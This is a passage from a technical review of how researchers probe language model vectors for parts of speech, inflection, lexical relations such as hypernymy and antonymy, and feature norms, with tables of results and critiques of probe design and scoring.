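In place of random tags they propose a control function, which replaces each contextual vector with something that depends only on the word. The gain is the extra information in the contextual vector. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with two such controls in eleven languages. One was fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The other gave each word an arbitrary vector of its own, which the probe adjusted during training. The remaining uncertainty about the tag, in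 bits, was as follows for four of the languages:

| Language | Before any vector | With BERT | With fastText | With word identity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

In English, BERT's vectors remove about 94 percent of the uncertainty about a word's part of speech, but fastText's fixed vectors remove 89 percent. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, by at most 9 percent of the initial uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that most of the information needed to tag a word is in the word itself, and that part of speech is a poor test of what a model learns about sentences. That conclusion is sound, and it is a reason not to read much into the last few points of any tagging score.

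Their theoretical result is that BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence itself does. Two different sentences almost never give exactly the same vectors, so in principle someone could work out the sentence from the vectors. The argument doesn't depend on how well BERT was trained, and it applies equally to a network with random weights, as long as different sentences give different vectors. Because this measure of information gives the same result for trained and untrained models, it is of little use for finding out what a model learned in training.

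The experiments in the table really compare how easily a probe can learn the tags from a limited amount of data, rather than measuring this quantity. In theory, a fastText vector can't hold more information about a word's tag than the word's identity does. Yet probes did better with fastText than with word identity in all eleven languages, because fastText gives similar words similar vectors, so a probe can handle a word it has never seen. In theory, BERT can't do worse than fastText either, but it did in Turkish, because a finite training set wasn't enough for the probe to find everything in BERT's vectors. Pimentel and colleagues say future work should focus on defining ease of extraction, though they don't attempt it.

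### Counting the bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers such a definition. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors for a list of words, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the vectors make the tags easy to predict, a short message is enough. The message has to include the tags that the probe fails to predict and the probe itself, since Bob needs it to decode the message. A probe that reaches high accuracy only by storing a label for every word therefore takes many bits to send.

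One way to compute the length is the online code. Alice sends the tags in blocks. For the first block, with no probe yet, each of the *K* possible tags costs log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If the blocks end at words *t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub>, …, *t<sub>S</sub>*, the total is

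L = *t*<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *K* − Σ<sub>i=1</sub><sup>S−1</sup> log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*(tags of words *t<sub>i</sub>* + 1 to *t<sub>i+1</sub>* | their vectors),

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probe trained on the first *t<sub>i</sub>* words. In this version nobody sends the probe's weights. A probe that needs many examples pays for them through long messages in the early blocks.

In an invented example, 800 word occurrences each have one of four tags, and some words occur more than once. Without a probe, specifying each tag takes 2 bits, or 1,600 bits in all.

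| Occurrences sent | Probe trained on | Bits per real tag | Bits per random tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 101–200 | the first 100 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 201–400 | the first 200 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 401–800 | the first 400 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Total | | 500 bits | 1,190 bits |

With more data, the probe might eventually predict the random tags as accurately as the real ones. The totals would still differ, because the probe can learn the pattern in the real tags from a few hundred examples but has to learn the random tags word by word.

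Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. A weight that can take many values without harming the predictions needs few bits. Training with this code also removes unneeded parts of the probe. On ELMo's first layer, the probe started with 1,000 units in each of two hidden layers, and training kept 55 and 35 of them for real tags and 272 and 260 for random tags.

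They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a larger multilayer probe. The results with the online code, in percent and in thousands of bits, were:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

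Sending the tags without a probe would take about 5.1 million bits. At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, which makes selectivity negative. The cause is the ambiguity that Pimentel and colleagues complained about. Layer 0 gives *love* the same vector in every sentence, so the probe can't tell the noun from the verb, but it can learn the random tag for *love*, which never changes. Code length still distinguishes the real tags from the random ones, which take almost twice as many bits.

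Description length also ranks layers differently from selectivity. Hewitt and Liang had found that a linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 percent) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), and asked which layer represents parts of speech better. In Voita and Titov's results, the first layer needs fewer bits for the real tags. The description length of the random tags changes most between the layers, rising from 515 to 717. The second layer is more selective because word identity is harder to extract from it, even though parts of speech are, if anything, slightly harder to extract too. Selectivity does not separate these two effects, which is its most serious weakness as a way to rank layers.

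Code length was also steadier than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe sizes at layer 0. Accuracy was higher on the random tags with eight of them, but code length was shorter for the real tags with all ten. With a different random start, layer 2 ranked above layer 1 by accuracy, but their order by code length never changed.

Hewitt and Liang were right that accuracy hides how much a probe learned for itself, and Voita and Titov's code length measures this without a control task. But code length still depends on the type of probe and, in the online version, on the order of the data. A figure such as 96 thousand bits is also hard to interpret without another to compare it with. The most useful comparison is with the same network before training. In a second experiment, on a different collection of text, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors and gave random weights to the layers above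 them. At layer 1, the probe's accuracy dropped only from 97.8 to 95.7 percent, but the code grew by half, from 192 to 294 thousand bits. The random layers still mix neighbouring words into each vector, which helps the probe, but training helps it considerably more.

### Random tags depend on the model too

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task, since no model could have random tags in its vectors. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that this isn't quite true. They tested GPT-2 with two ordinary probes and with a method of their own. Their method trains no separate classifier. It puts 200 trained vectors in front of the text, followed by the sentence and the word in question, and GPT-2, whose own weights stay fixed, then gives a probability to each of a set of new tokens that stand for the tags. They also ran every test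 on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Untrained copy, real tags | Untrained copy, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Every method did much worse at predicting the random tags from the untrained copy than from the trained GPT-2. To memorise a random tag for *river*, a probe must be able to recognise *river* in the vector, which is easier with GPT-2's trained vectors than with the untrained copy's. The control score therefore reflects how well the vector preserves the word's identity as well as how much the probe can store.

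Selectivity and the untrained network lead to opposite conclusions about the prompting method. It has the lowest selectivity of the three methods (19.8 points, against 24.4 and 40.8), but it also learns the least on the untrained network, where it barely beats guessing the most frequent tag, which suggests that it learns little by itself. Li and colleagues prefer the second conclusion. They also acknowledge that the trained vectors in front of the text may not work when the rest of the network is random, in which case the low score doesn't show that the method learns nothing by itself. The two ordinary probes are also hard to compare, because the linear probe used only GPT-2's last layer while the multilayer probe used all of them.

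Together, though, the two controls are good evidence that GPT-2 encodes parts of speech. The linear probe scored only 3 points higher on real tags than on random ones with the untrained copy, but 41 points higher with the trained model. Better access to word identity would raise the scores on both real and random tags, so it can't explain why training helped so much more with the real ones.

### Word endings and word identity in 25 models

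Most of these methods were developed between 2019 and 2022 on models like ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Li and Subramani also applied control tasks to newer models, up to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, when they tested inflection and dictionary form in six languages. Inflection overlaps with part of speech, since only a verb can be in the past tense. Li and Subramani took words from hand-annotated sentences, gave each word form a random label for the control, and used both a linear probe and a multilayer probe with 64 hidden units.

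Selectivity for inflection was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale where 1 is 100 points of accuracy. For the dictionary form it was low, even at the early layers where the probe was most accurate, and ranged from about 0.02 to 0.18 in the English results. The smaller version of BERT is typical of this pattern. The scores for random labels below are accuracy minus selectivity.

| Linear probe on BERT, English | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
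|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, layer 0 | 0.934 | 0.586 | 0.348 |
| Inflection, last layer | 0.951 | 0.342 | 0.609 |
| Dictionary form, layer 0 | 0.858 | 0.764 | 0.094 |
| Dictionary form, last layer | 0.507 | 0.406 | 0.101 |

Predicting dictionary forms was unlikely to produce high selectivity. The form *walked* nearly always belongs to *walk*, so the task is close to looking up a fixed label for each word form, which is also what the probe has to do in the control task. Li and Subramani take the low selectivity to mean that the early accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations. But the score of 0.764 on random labels is itself evidence that BERT's vectors identify words, because the probe couldn't have matched random labels to words that it couldn't tell apart. Word identity is easy to decode from the early layers, but selectivity can't show this because it subtracts the accuracy on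 the control task.

The result for inflection is more informative. Selectivity nearly doubles between BERT's first layer and its last, but this doesn't mean that the last layer represents inflection nearly twice as well. Accuracy on inflection rises by less than 2 points, and selectivity grows because the random labels become harder to learn, as they did between ELMo's two layers.

The same caution applies to *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025), which built a control task for part-of-speech data in Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija Pidgin. Aduah and Meyer probed seven encoders with a multilayer probe of 50 hidden units. Selectivity was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and fell slightly at the end. They attribute this pattern to where models encode grammar, but some of the rise may instead come from the representations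 losing information about word identity. Their comparisons between models at similar depth are safer. AfroXLMR-large, a version of the general multilingual model XLM-R adapted to 17 African languages, did better than XLM-R itself. Selectivity was not consistently positive for Igbo, which had little related text in any of the models' training data.

In Li and Subramani's tests, the multilayer probe was usually less selective than the linear one, as in Hewitt and Liang. It was more accurate on dictionary forms, but it gained even more on the random labels. In Turkish, however, the multilayer probe found extra information about the dictionary form for several models, which the random labels didn't explain. Turkish builds long words from many endings, and a weighted sum may be too simple to separate the stem from the endings. Errors in all languages came mostly from rare words and rare categories,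 such as comparatives and superlatives, so a test of common words would have given higher scores.

Inflection also appears early in training. Li and Subramani probed copies of two models with about 7 billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Pythia, saved at different stages of training. Accuracy on inflection was already high in the earliest copies and barely improved, while accuracy on dictionary forms fell as training went on. Wang and colleagues found a comparable pattern for parts of speech in two smaller Pythia models. At each of 19 points in training, they measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to small changes in its vectors along the directions that a part-of-speech probe relies on. They subtracted the same measure for a control probe with random tags. In the model with 1 billion parameters, this difference peaked within roughly the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, when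 the model was only beginning to predict text, and then declined but stayed above zero.

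## Can a model tell synonyms, opposites, categories and parts apart?

Tests of lexical relations use pairs of words because a lexical relation, unlike a part of speech, holds between words. For example, *bird* is a category only in relation to words like *robin*. For most relations, the order of the two words matters.

| Relation | What the second word is | Example | The same pair reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
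| Synonymy | A word with the same meaning | *sofa*, *couch* | Synonymy |
| Antonymy | The opposite | *hot*, *cold* | Antonymy |
| Hypernymy | A broader category | *robin*, *bird* | Hyponymy |
| Hyponymy | A narrower kind | *bird*, *robin* | Hypernymy |
| Meronymy | A part | *building*, *wall* | Holonymy |
| Holonymy | The whole | *wall*, *building* | Meronymy |

Hypernymy is also transitive. A robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, so a robin is an animal. The part-whole relation isn't reliably transitive. A handle is part of a door and a door is part of a house, but few people would call the handle part of the house.

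Most tests take their correct answers from WordNet, a database of English that George Miller's group built at Princeton. WordNet groups words that share a sense into sets called synsets, gives each a short definition, and links them by the relations above. *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models* (Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto, 2021) puts WordNet's size at 117,000 synsets, more than 82,000 of them for nouns.

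WordNet records relations between senses of words, but most tests show a model only the words. Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, give the example of *night* and *day*. They are opposites if *day* means the hours of light, but if it means 24 hours, the night is part of the day. A test that accepts only one answer penalises a model for giving the other.

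The MIT suite uses three sets of word pairs. CogALex-V comes from a 2016 competition and has 3,054 training pairs and 4,260 test pairs, each labelled as synonyms, antonyms, category and member (hypernyms), part and whole, or random. BLESS (2011) lists categories, parts, qualities, typical events and unrelated words for 200 concrete nouns. ROOT09 (2016) has only categories, random pairs, and pairs from the same category, such as *hawk* and *robin*. BLESS and ROOT09 have no synonyms or opposites, so only CogALex-V tests whether a model can tell all four relations apart.

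### Subtracting one word from another

In 2013, researchers found that adding and subtracting word vectors could solve analogies. For example, the vector for *king*, minus the vector for *man*, plus the vector for *woman*, is close to the vector for *queen*. One explanation is that subtraction cancels what two words share and leaves the relation between them.

Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, tested this idea on 12,458 word pairs with 15 relations, including grammatical ones such as *know* and *knew*. A classifier trained on the difference vectors was very accurate as long as every pair had one of the 15 relations. It did poorly when they added random word pairs, but improved substantially when they also added artificial wrong pairs to the training data.

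Zhuang and colleagues use the same design for CogALex-V. They take the vectors of both words from the same layer, subtract one from the other, and train a classifier to choose among the five labels. They leave out words that people usually learn after the age of ten, which reduces the data to 2,704 training pairs and 3,900 test pairs. They call the classifier linear in the main text, but in the appendix they describe it as a multilayer network from a standard software package, with default settings. The appendix is more specific, and a multilayer network suits the task much better.

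Of the 3,900 test pairs, 2,770 are random, so a classifier that always answers "random" is right 71 percent of the time. To avoid rewarding this, Zhuang and colleagues report a macro-averaged F1 score. The F1 score for a label combines precision *P*, the share of the classifier's uses of the label that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of the pairs with that label that it finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

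A classifier that always answers "random" has a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 1 on that label, so its F1 is 2 × 0.71 / 1.71 = 0.83. Its F1 on each of the other four labels is 0 because it never gets them right. The macro average is the plain mean of the five scores, 0.83 / 5, or about 0.17. The 1,130 related pairs make up less than a third of the test but determine most of the score. On this measure, the models that learned words only from pictures did worse than those trained on text, and Zhuang and colleagues found the same pattern on BLESS and ROOT09.

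Subtracting one word's vector from the other's creates a problem that the macro average doesn't fix. If the difference between *sofa* and *couch* is the vector *d*, then the difference between *couch* and *sofa* is −*d*, and both should be labelled "synonym". If *hot* and *cold* give *e*, then *e* and −*e* should both be labelled "antonym". No linear classifier can label all four vectors correctly.

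To see why, let *s*(*x*) be the classifier's total for "synonym" minus its total for "antonym". Since both totals are weighted sums plus a constant, *s*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b* for some weights *w* and constant *b*. If the classifier labels both orders of *sofa* and *couch* correctly, then

*w*·*d* + *b* > 0 and −*w*·*d* + *b* > 0.

Adding the two gives 2*b* > 0. If it also labels both orders of *hot* and *cold* correctly, *s* must be negative for *e* and −*e*, and adding those two values gives 2*b* < 0. The constant *b* can't be both positive and negative, so at least one of the four answers is wrong, whatever the vectors are.

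This argument also has a geometric version. The region a linear classifier assigns to any label is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The lines from *d* to −*d* and from *e* to −*e* both pass through zero, so zero would need both labels. "Random" is symmetric too, so a linear classifier can get both orders right for at most one of the three labels "synonym", "antonym" and "random".

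A multilayer network avoids the problem. One of its intermediate sums can keep *w*·*x* when it is positive, and another can keep −*w*·*x* when that is positive. Their sum is the absolute value of *w*·*x*, which is the same for *d* and −*d*. Vylomova and colleagues instead avoided the problem by leaving out symmetric relations such as synonymy. A linear classifier can still score well on a list that gives each pair in only one order, but the score then depends partly on the order in which the words happen to be listed.

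### When a probe learns the words and not the relation

A linear classifier on difference vectors also can't check whether two words belong together. Let *s*(*x*, *y*) = *w*·(*y* − *x*) + *b* be its total for "hypernym" minus its total for "random", where *x* and *y* are the two words' vectors. This splits into one term for each word and a constant, with no term that depends on both words, so

*s*(*dog*, *animal*) + *s*(*car*, *vehicle*) = *s*(*dog*, *vehicle*) + *s*(*car*, *animal*).

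If the classifier correctly prefers "hypernym" to "random" for both pairs on the left, the left side is positive, so at least one total on the right is positive too. The classifier therefore wrongly prefers "hypernym" for *dog* and *vehicle* or for *car* and *animal*. In effect, it has learned which words tend to name categories.

More flexible probes can take the same shortcut. If *animal* is the second word in many of the training pairs labelled "hypernym", a probe can learn to answer "hypernym" for any pair containing *animal*. Omer Levy and colleagues described this problem, now known as lexical memorisation, in 2015. *Instantiation* (2018) explains that splitting the pairs at random doesn't prevent it, because *animal* may be paired with *dog* in the training set and with *cat* in the test set.

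Splitting the data by word, so that no word in the test pairs occurs in the training pairs, keeps a model from scoring well by memorising words. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, found that the validation pairs also need their own words, because otherwise the settings that do best on them favour memorising. They had to discard every pair whose two words fell on different sides of the split, which left 28,295 pairs.

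In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) describe a 2020 study by Ravichander and colleagues in which a probe on BERT's vectors had to decide whether one word was a hypernym (a broader category) of another. When the probe's training data included the narrower word but not the category, its accuracy was above 0.90. When the data included neither word, accuracy was below 0.60, close to chance. Memorisation is evidently not limited to category words like *animal*.

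Shwartz and colleagues argue for random splits, according to *HyperLex* (2016), a set of 2,616 word pairs that people rated for how far one word is a kind of the other. They reason that, in practice, a system has usually seen at least one word of a new pair in other pairs, and it is useful to learn that *animal* often names a category. This is a fair point about a system built to sort words. A probe, though, is meant to show what the language model's vectors contain, and it learned that *animal* is a common category from the labels it was trained on.

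Another remedy is to give the classifier evidence about the two words together. *Path-based vs. Distributional Information in Recognizing Lexical Semantic Relations* (Shwartz and Dagan, 2016) combined word vectors with the grammatical links between the two words in sentences that contain both. The combination worked for several relations at once. But it also tests what a collection of text shows about a pair, so it is weaker evidence about the vectors alone.

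### What stricter probes find

Probes seem to recover much more of WordNet on some tests than on others. Aspillaga and colleagues trained a multilayer probe to decide whether one concept was a kind of another, using vectors from nine language models. F1 ranged from 0.77 for word2vec, an older method with one vector per word, to 0.84 for RoBERTa, a version of BERT. They then used the probe's predictions to rebuild a piece of WordNet with 46 concepts. The closest tree, from BERT, was still 49 edits away from the real one, more than one per concept. Word2vec's was 59 edits away.

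These results conflict less than they seem to, because the pairwise test had equal numbers of related and unrelated pairs, while most pairs in a real hierarchy are unrelated. For example, 46 concepts form 2,070 ordered pairs. If 200 of those are true links and the probe is wrong on 15 percent of both linked and unlinked pairs, it will find 170 true links and about 280 false ones.

*Relation Geometry*, published in July 2026, uses a much stricter test. It covers all six relations and uses nouns from SemCor, a collection of articles in which people marked the WordNet sense of each word. The training and test pairs share no dictionary forms, so if *leg* is in a training pair, *legs* can't be in a test pair. The two words of a pair also never come from the same sentence.

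The study replaces subtraction with a bilinear probe. For each relation *r*, it learns a matrix *W<sub>r</sub>* and computes the score

*z<sub>r</sub>* = *x*<sup>T</sup> *W<sub>r</sub>* *y*,

which multiplies every number in *x* by every number in *y*, weights each product and adds them all up. Because each product involves both words, the probe can check whether they match. It can also handle order: if *W<sub>r</sub>* is symmetric, swapping the words doesn't change the score, which is what synonyms and opposites need.

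Each score below is a probe's F1 minus the F1 of the same kind of probe trained on random vectors, which can learn only how common each relation is. The last column is the share of pairs that the Llama probe labels correctly in both orders, minus the same share for the random-vector probe.

| Relation | fastText | ModernBERT | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama, both orders right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
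| Hyponymy | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Holonymy | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Meronymy | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Synonymy | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Antonymy | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Unrelated | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.46 | – |

The probes distinguished related words from unrelated ones far better than they distinguished one relation from another. The low score for synonyms is the most surprising result, since models are supposed to learn that words are alike from the similar contexts they occur in. *Relation Geometry* presents it as possible evidence that a model cannot learn word meaning purely from how words are distributed in text.

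That conclusion seems too strong. A bilinear probe on Llama's vectors has 4,096 × 4,096 weights for each relation, about 117 million for the seven labels, and the 95,066 antonym examples come from only 137 pairs of senses. A probe of this size could easily fit those pairs without learning anything that carries over to new words. The much smaller fastText probe, with 630,000 weights, did best on antonyms. The paper's explanation is instead that antonymy depends more on the particular words and less on their context. The main results also use each model's final layer, which in a decoder is seldom the best one for word meaning.

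The study also tested transitivity. It trained the probes only on direct links, such as *robin* and *bird*, and tested them on links of two to nine steps, such as *robin* and *animal*. The adjusted score for Llama stayed above 0.10 up to six steps and fell below zero at nine. Results were more promising in an earlier study of BERT by Lin and Ng (2022), where a probe that got both steps right also got the combined link right about 80 percent of the time, but its training data included indirect links.

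Garcia (2021) tested BERT with sentences such as *we're going to the airport by coach*, replacing *coach* with either *bus* or *bicycle*. In fewer than half of the cases, the synonym's vector was closer to the original word's vector than the other replacement's was. Proietti and Lenci (2025) looked for a single direction in Llama-2-7B's vectors that separates wholes from parts, and found one only for certain categories, such as vehicles and mammals.

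### Filling in the blank

A researcher can give the model a sentence such as *A robin is a* and see which word it ranks highest, instead of training a probe. This method adds no new weights that could memorise the answers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) reviews the early studies of this kind, all of which tested BERT.

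Allyson Ettinger (2020) tested BERT on the categories of 18 nouns. Its first choice was the expected category about 40 percent of the time, and the expected category was always among its first five choices. Ravichander and colleagues (2020) tested 576 nouns with only one sense and found an accuracy of 0.68, which fell to 0.44 when they made the nouns plural. They concluded that BERT's knowledge of categories wasn't robust, because someone who knows that a robin is a bird also knows that robins are birds.

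Part of the higher score may have come from the article before the blank. Given *a hammer is a*, the larger BERT model offered *hammer*, *tool* and *weapon*, but given *a hammer is an*, it offered *object*, *instrument* and *axe*. Ravichander and colleagues always used the article that fitted the correct answer, so *a moth is an* ruled out most of the wrong answers when the correct one was *insect*.

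Hanna and Mareček (2021) tried several prompts for a noun's category, including *my favorite robin is a* and *a robin is a type of*, on 863 nouns from 25 categories. The best accuracy was 0.48. Adding an example sentence in front to show which sense of the noun was meant lowered accuracy by about 0.05. Only the model's first answer counted, so a noun with two correct categories, such as *orange* (*fruit* and *color*), could get at most half the credit.

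These figures are historical, since BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards. The problems with wording and scoring apply to newer models too.

### Six models against 48 people

Cao and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) extended the blank-filling test to all six relations and gave people the same test. They combined 40 sentence patterns with nouns to make 10,507 questions, such as *a wall is a part of a* and *an answer is similar to a*. Where the blank needed an article, they ran the question with both *a* and *an* and combined the results according to how common each article is.

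To avoid the problem with *orange*, they accepted a set of answers for each question. They collected every suitable word that WordNet lists for any sense of the noun, including categories and kinds up to two steps away, and removed words that had more than one relation to it. The sets average about 20 words for hyponymy, since a noun like *bird* has many kinds, but only 1.1 for antonymy.

The models were two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and Llama 3, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. The people were 48 crowd workers. Four of them answered each question with up to five nouns, which Cao and colleagues pooled and ranked by frequency. They compared the ranked lists on five measures:

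- Soundness is how often the top answer is correct.
- Completeness is the share of the accepted answers that appear near the top of the list.
- Symmetry, which applies only to synonyms and antonyms, is how often each word of a pair brings up the other.
- Prototypicality is how closely the model's ranking matches the people's, with extra weight on the top answer. The people's first choice for the whole that a wall is part of was *building*, for example.
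- Distinguishability is how far the correct answers rank above words with a different relation. A list for the wholes that contain a wall should not place *arch*, which WordNet gives as a part of a wall, above *house*. The summary score runs from 0 to 30, because there are 30 ordered pairs of relations to tell apart.

| Measure | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness, antonymy | 0.90 | 0.57 |
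| Soundness, other relations | 0.54 to 0.75 | mostly about 0.30 |
| Completeness, relations other than antonymy | 0.38 to 0.50 | below 0.25 |
| Symmetry, antonymy | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Symmetry, synonymy | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Distinguishability | 21.3 | 12.3 |

Prototypicality has no human score because people's answers are the standard. The models reached about 0.40 for antonymy and stayed below 0.30 for the other relations tested.

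Larger models were not always much better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama averaged only 0.01 higher in soundness than the 8-billion version. The larger RoBERTa, with 355 million parameters, beat both Llamas at naming kinds and parts, though the Llamas were mostly better at naming categories and wholes. Cao and colleagues connect this difference to the "reversal curse", the finding that left-to-right models can often recall a fact in one direction but not the other.

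People did better than the models, but the scoring probably exaggerates the gap. The workers knew they had to answer with nouns, while the models were only continuing a sentence. For *an answer is similar to a*, the Llama models' top three words included *in* and *but*, which don't show whether the models know its synonyms. The answer key is also imperfect, since it counted *university* as wrong when people and models named it as the whole that a professor belongs to. People averaged only 0.66 for soundness across the five relations other than antonymy.

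### Why opposites stand apart

Both people and models did best on antonyms, on every measure. One reason is that opposites are conventional. Nearly everyone gives *cold* as the opposite of *hot*, while a request for a kind of bird has many good answers. All the workers gave only one word, and the same one, in 6.11 percent of the antonym questions, compared with 0.12 percent of the questions about parts.

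Another likely reason is that opposites often appear together in phrases such as *day or night*, so a model can learn the pair without learning how the two words are related. The models' mistakes support this. For *an answer is similar to a*, five of the six ranked *question* first, though the correct answer is a synonym. BERT and RoBERTa tended to give opposites whichever relation the sentence tested, and this tendency would account for part of a high score on antonyms.

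But co-occurrence can't be the whole explanation. In a study from October 2026, Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka showed models definitions instead of words, and excluded every pair in which a definition contained the word it defined. The models still chose "antonym" too often. When they gave a wrong but consistent answer for a hypernym pair, it was "antonym" in 52 percent of cases without examples in the prompt and 64 percent with them. Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka suggest that the models detect that two meanings are similar but contrasting, as opposites are, but not that one includes the other.

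### Definitions in both orders

The study by Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka is also the best recent evidence on whether current models can classify relations. It uses 3,069 pairs of WordNet senses, each with definitions in English, Greek, Romanian, Turkish and Japanese. A model is given two definitions and outputs a digit for one of five relations: hypernymy, hyponymy, holonymy, meronymy or antonymy. It is then given the same definitions in the opposite order, and the answer counts only if both predictions are correct. For example, a model that labels the definition of *robin* followed by the definition of *bird* as hypernymy must label the reverse order as hyponymy.

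They tested 17 models, 15 with downloadable weights and two from OpenAI, without examples in the prompt and with five. For comparison, they trained a small classifier on vectors of the definitions, and also scored random guesses that follow the frequency of each relation. These are F1 scores for some of the better models:

| Model | Antonymy | Hypernymy | Holonymy | Average | Average with five examples |
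|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Trained classifier | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Random guesses | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

No model averaged above 0.5, and only eight of the 17 significantly beat random guessing. The models did worst on parts and wholes, which they often mistook for kinds and categories. No model beat the trained classifier on parts and wholes, so the definitions contain usable information.

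For hypernymy, the models most often labeled a word pair correctly in one order and incorrectly in the other. In about 70 percent of those cases, the model gave the same label both times, as if a robin were a kind of bird and a bird were a kind of robin. If the models were generally sensitive to prompt order, the label would be more likely to change, so the paper argues that their knowledge of the relation's direction is weak.

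The scores are weaker evidence of what the best systems of late 2026 can do, because the study left out the strongest models available and made the others answer at once, in a single digit, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The study also had no human comparison, and its antonym scores rest on only 78 pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna's average fell from 0.48 to 0.33 when the prompt included five worked examples. The examples can't have removed any of the model's knowledge of relations, so much of the score must depend on how the model interprets the task.

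### Consistency up a chain of categories

Some tests check whether a model's answers stay coherent as a category gets broader. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) uses a measure called hierarchical consistency. Each question about a specific thing, such as a dog, comes with versions that replace *dog* with its broader categories. The model gets credit only if it answers the original and every version correctly. A model can therefore score low on consistency even if it answers most individual questions correctly. For example, a model that was right on 90 percent of questions, with independent errors, would answer every question in a set of five correctly only 59 percent of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.59).

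*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) applies the same idea to a model's plausibility ratings for an event described at each level of a WordNet chain. Suppose a model rates *she ate a banana* at 0.9, *she ate a fruit* at 0.3 and *she ate some food* at 0.9. Anyone who ate a banana ate a fruit, so the lower score for *fruit* is inconsistent. One of the study's two measures, the local extremum rate, counts how often a level scores higher or lower than both of its neighbours. It can expose a contradiction using only the chain and the model's scores, so nobody has to decide how plausible each sentence should be.

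## Can the properties people list for a thing be predicted from its word vector?

Most people know that a banana is a fruit, and also that it is yellow, tastes sweet and is peeled before eating. Psychologists collect this kind of knowledge by giving people a word and asking them to list properties of the thing it names. They call the resulting collections feature norms, and the MIT suite uses one to test whether a probe can predict a word's listed properties from its vector.

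### From 30 lists to one

For *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013) collected property lists from 123 native speakers of British English. Participants saw words such as *zebra* on a web page. For each property, they picked a relation from a menu (*is*, *has*, *does*, *made of*, or a blank for anything else) and completed the phrase. The researchers asked for at least five properties per word, and 30 people described each word.

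The next stage took a lot of judgement. A program removed words like *very* and split compound answers, so that *has a long neck* also counted as *has a neck*. The researchers then corrected the output by hand and merged answers that meant the same thing. For example, they merged *made of cloth*, *made of fabric* and *made of material* because different people had written them, which suggested that everyone meant the same property.

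A feature's score is its production frequency, the number of people out of 30 who gave it. These are some of the counts for *turtle*, from before the cleaning by hand:

| Feature of *turtle* | People out of 30 |
|---|---|
| has a shell | 23 |
| swims | 18 |
| is a reptile | 10 |
| lays eggs | 9 |
| is green | 8 |
| is slow | 7 |
| has four legs | 5 |
| has flippers | 4 |
| has a tail | 4 |
| has skin | 4 |
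| has a head | 2 |
| is cold-blooded | 1 |

The two people counted as listing *has a head* for a turtle had both written *has a small head*, and the program split off *has a head* as a separate feature. It seems that nobody thought having a head was worth mentioning on its own.

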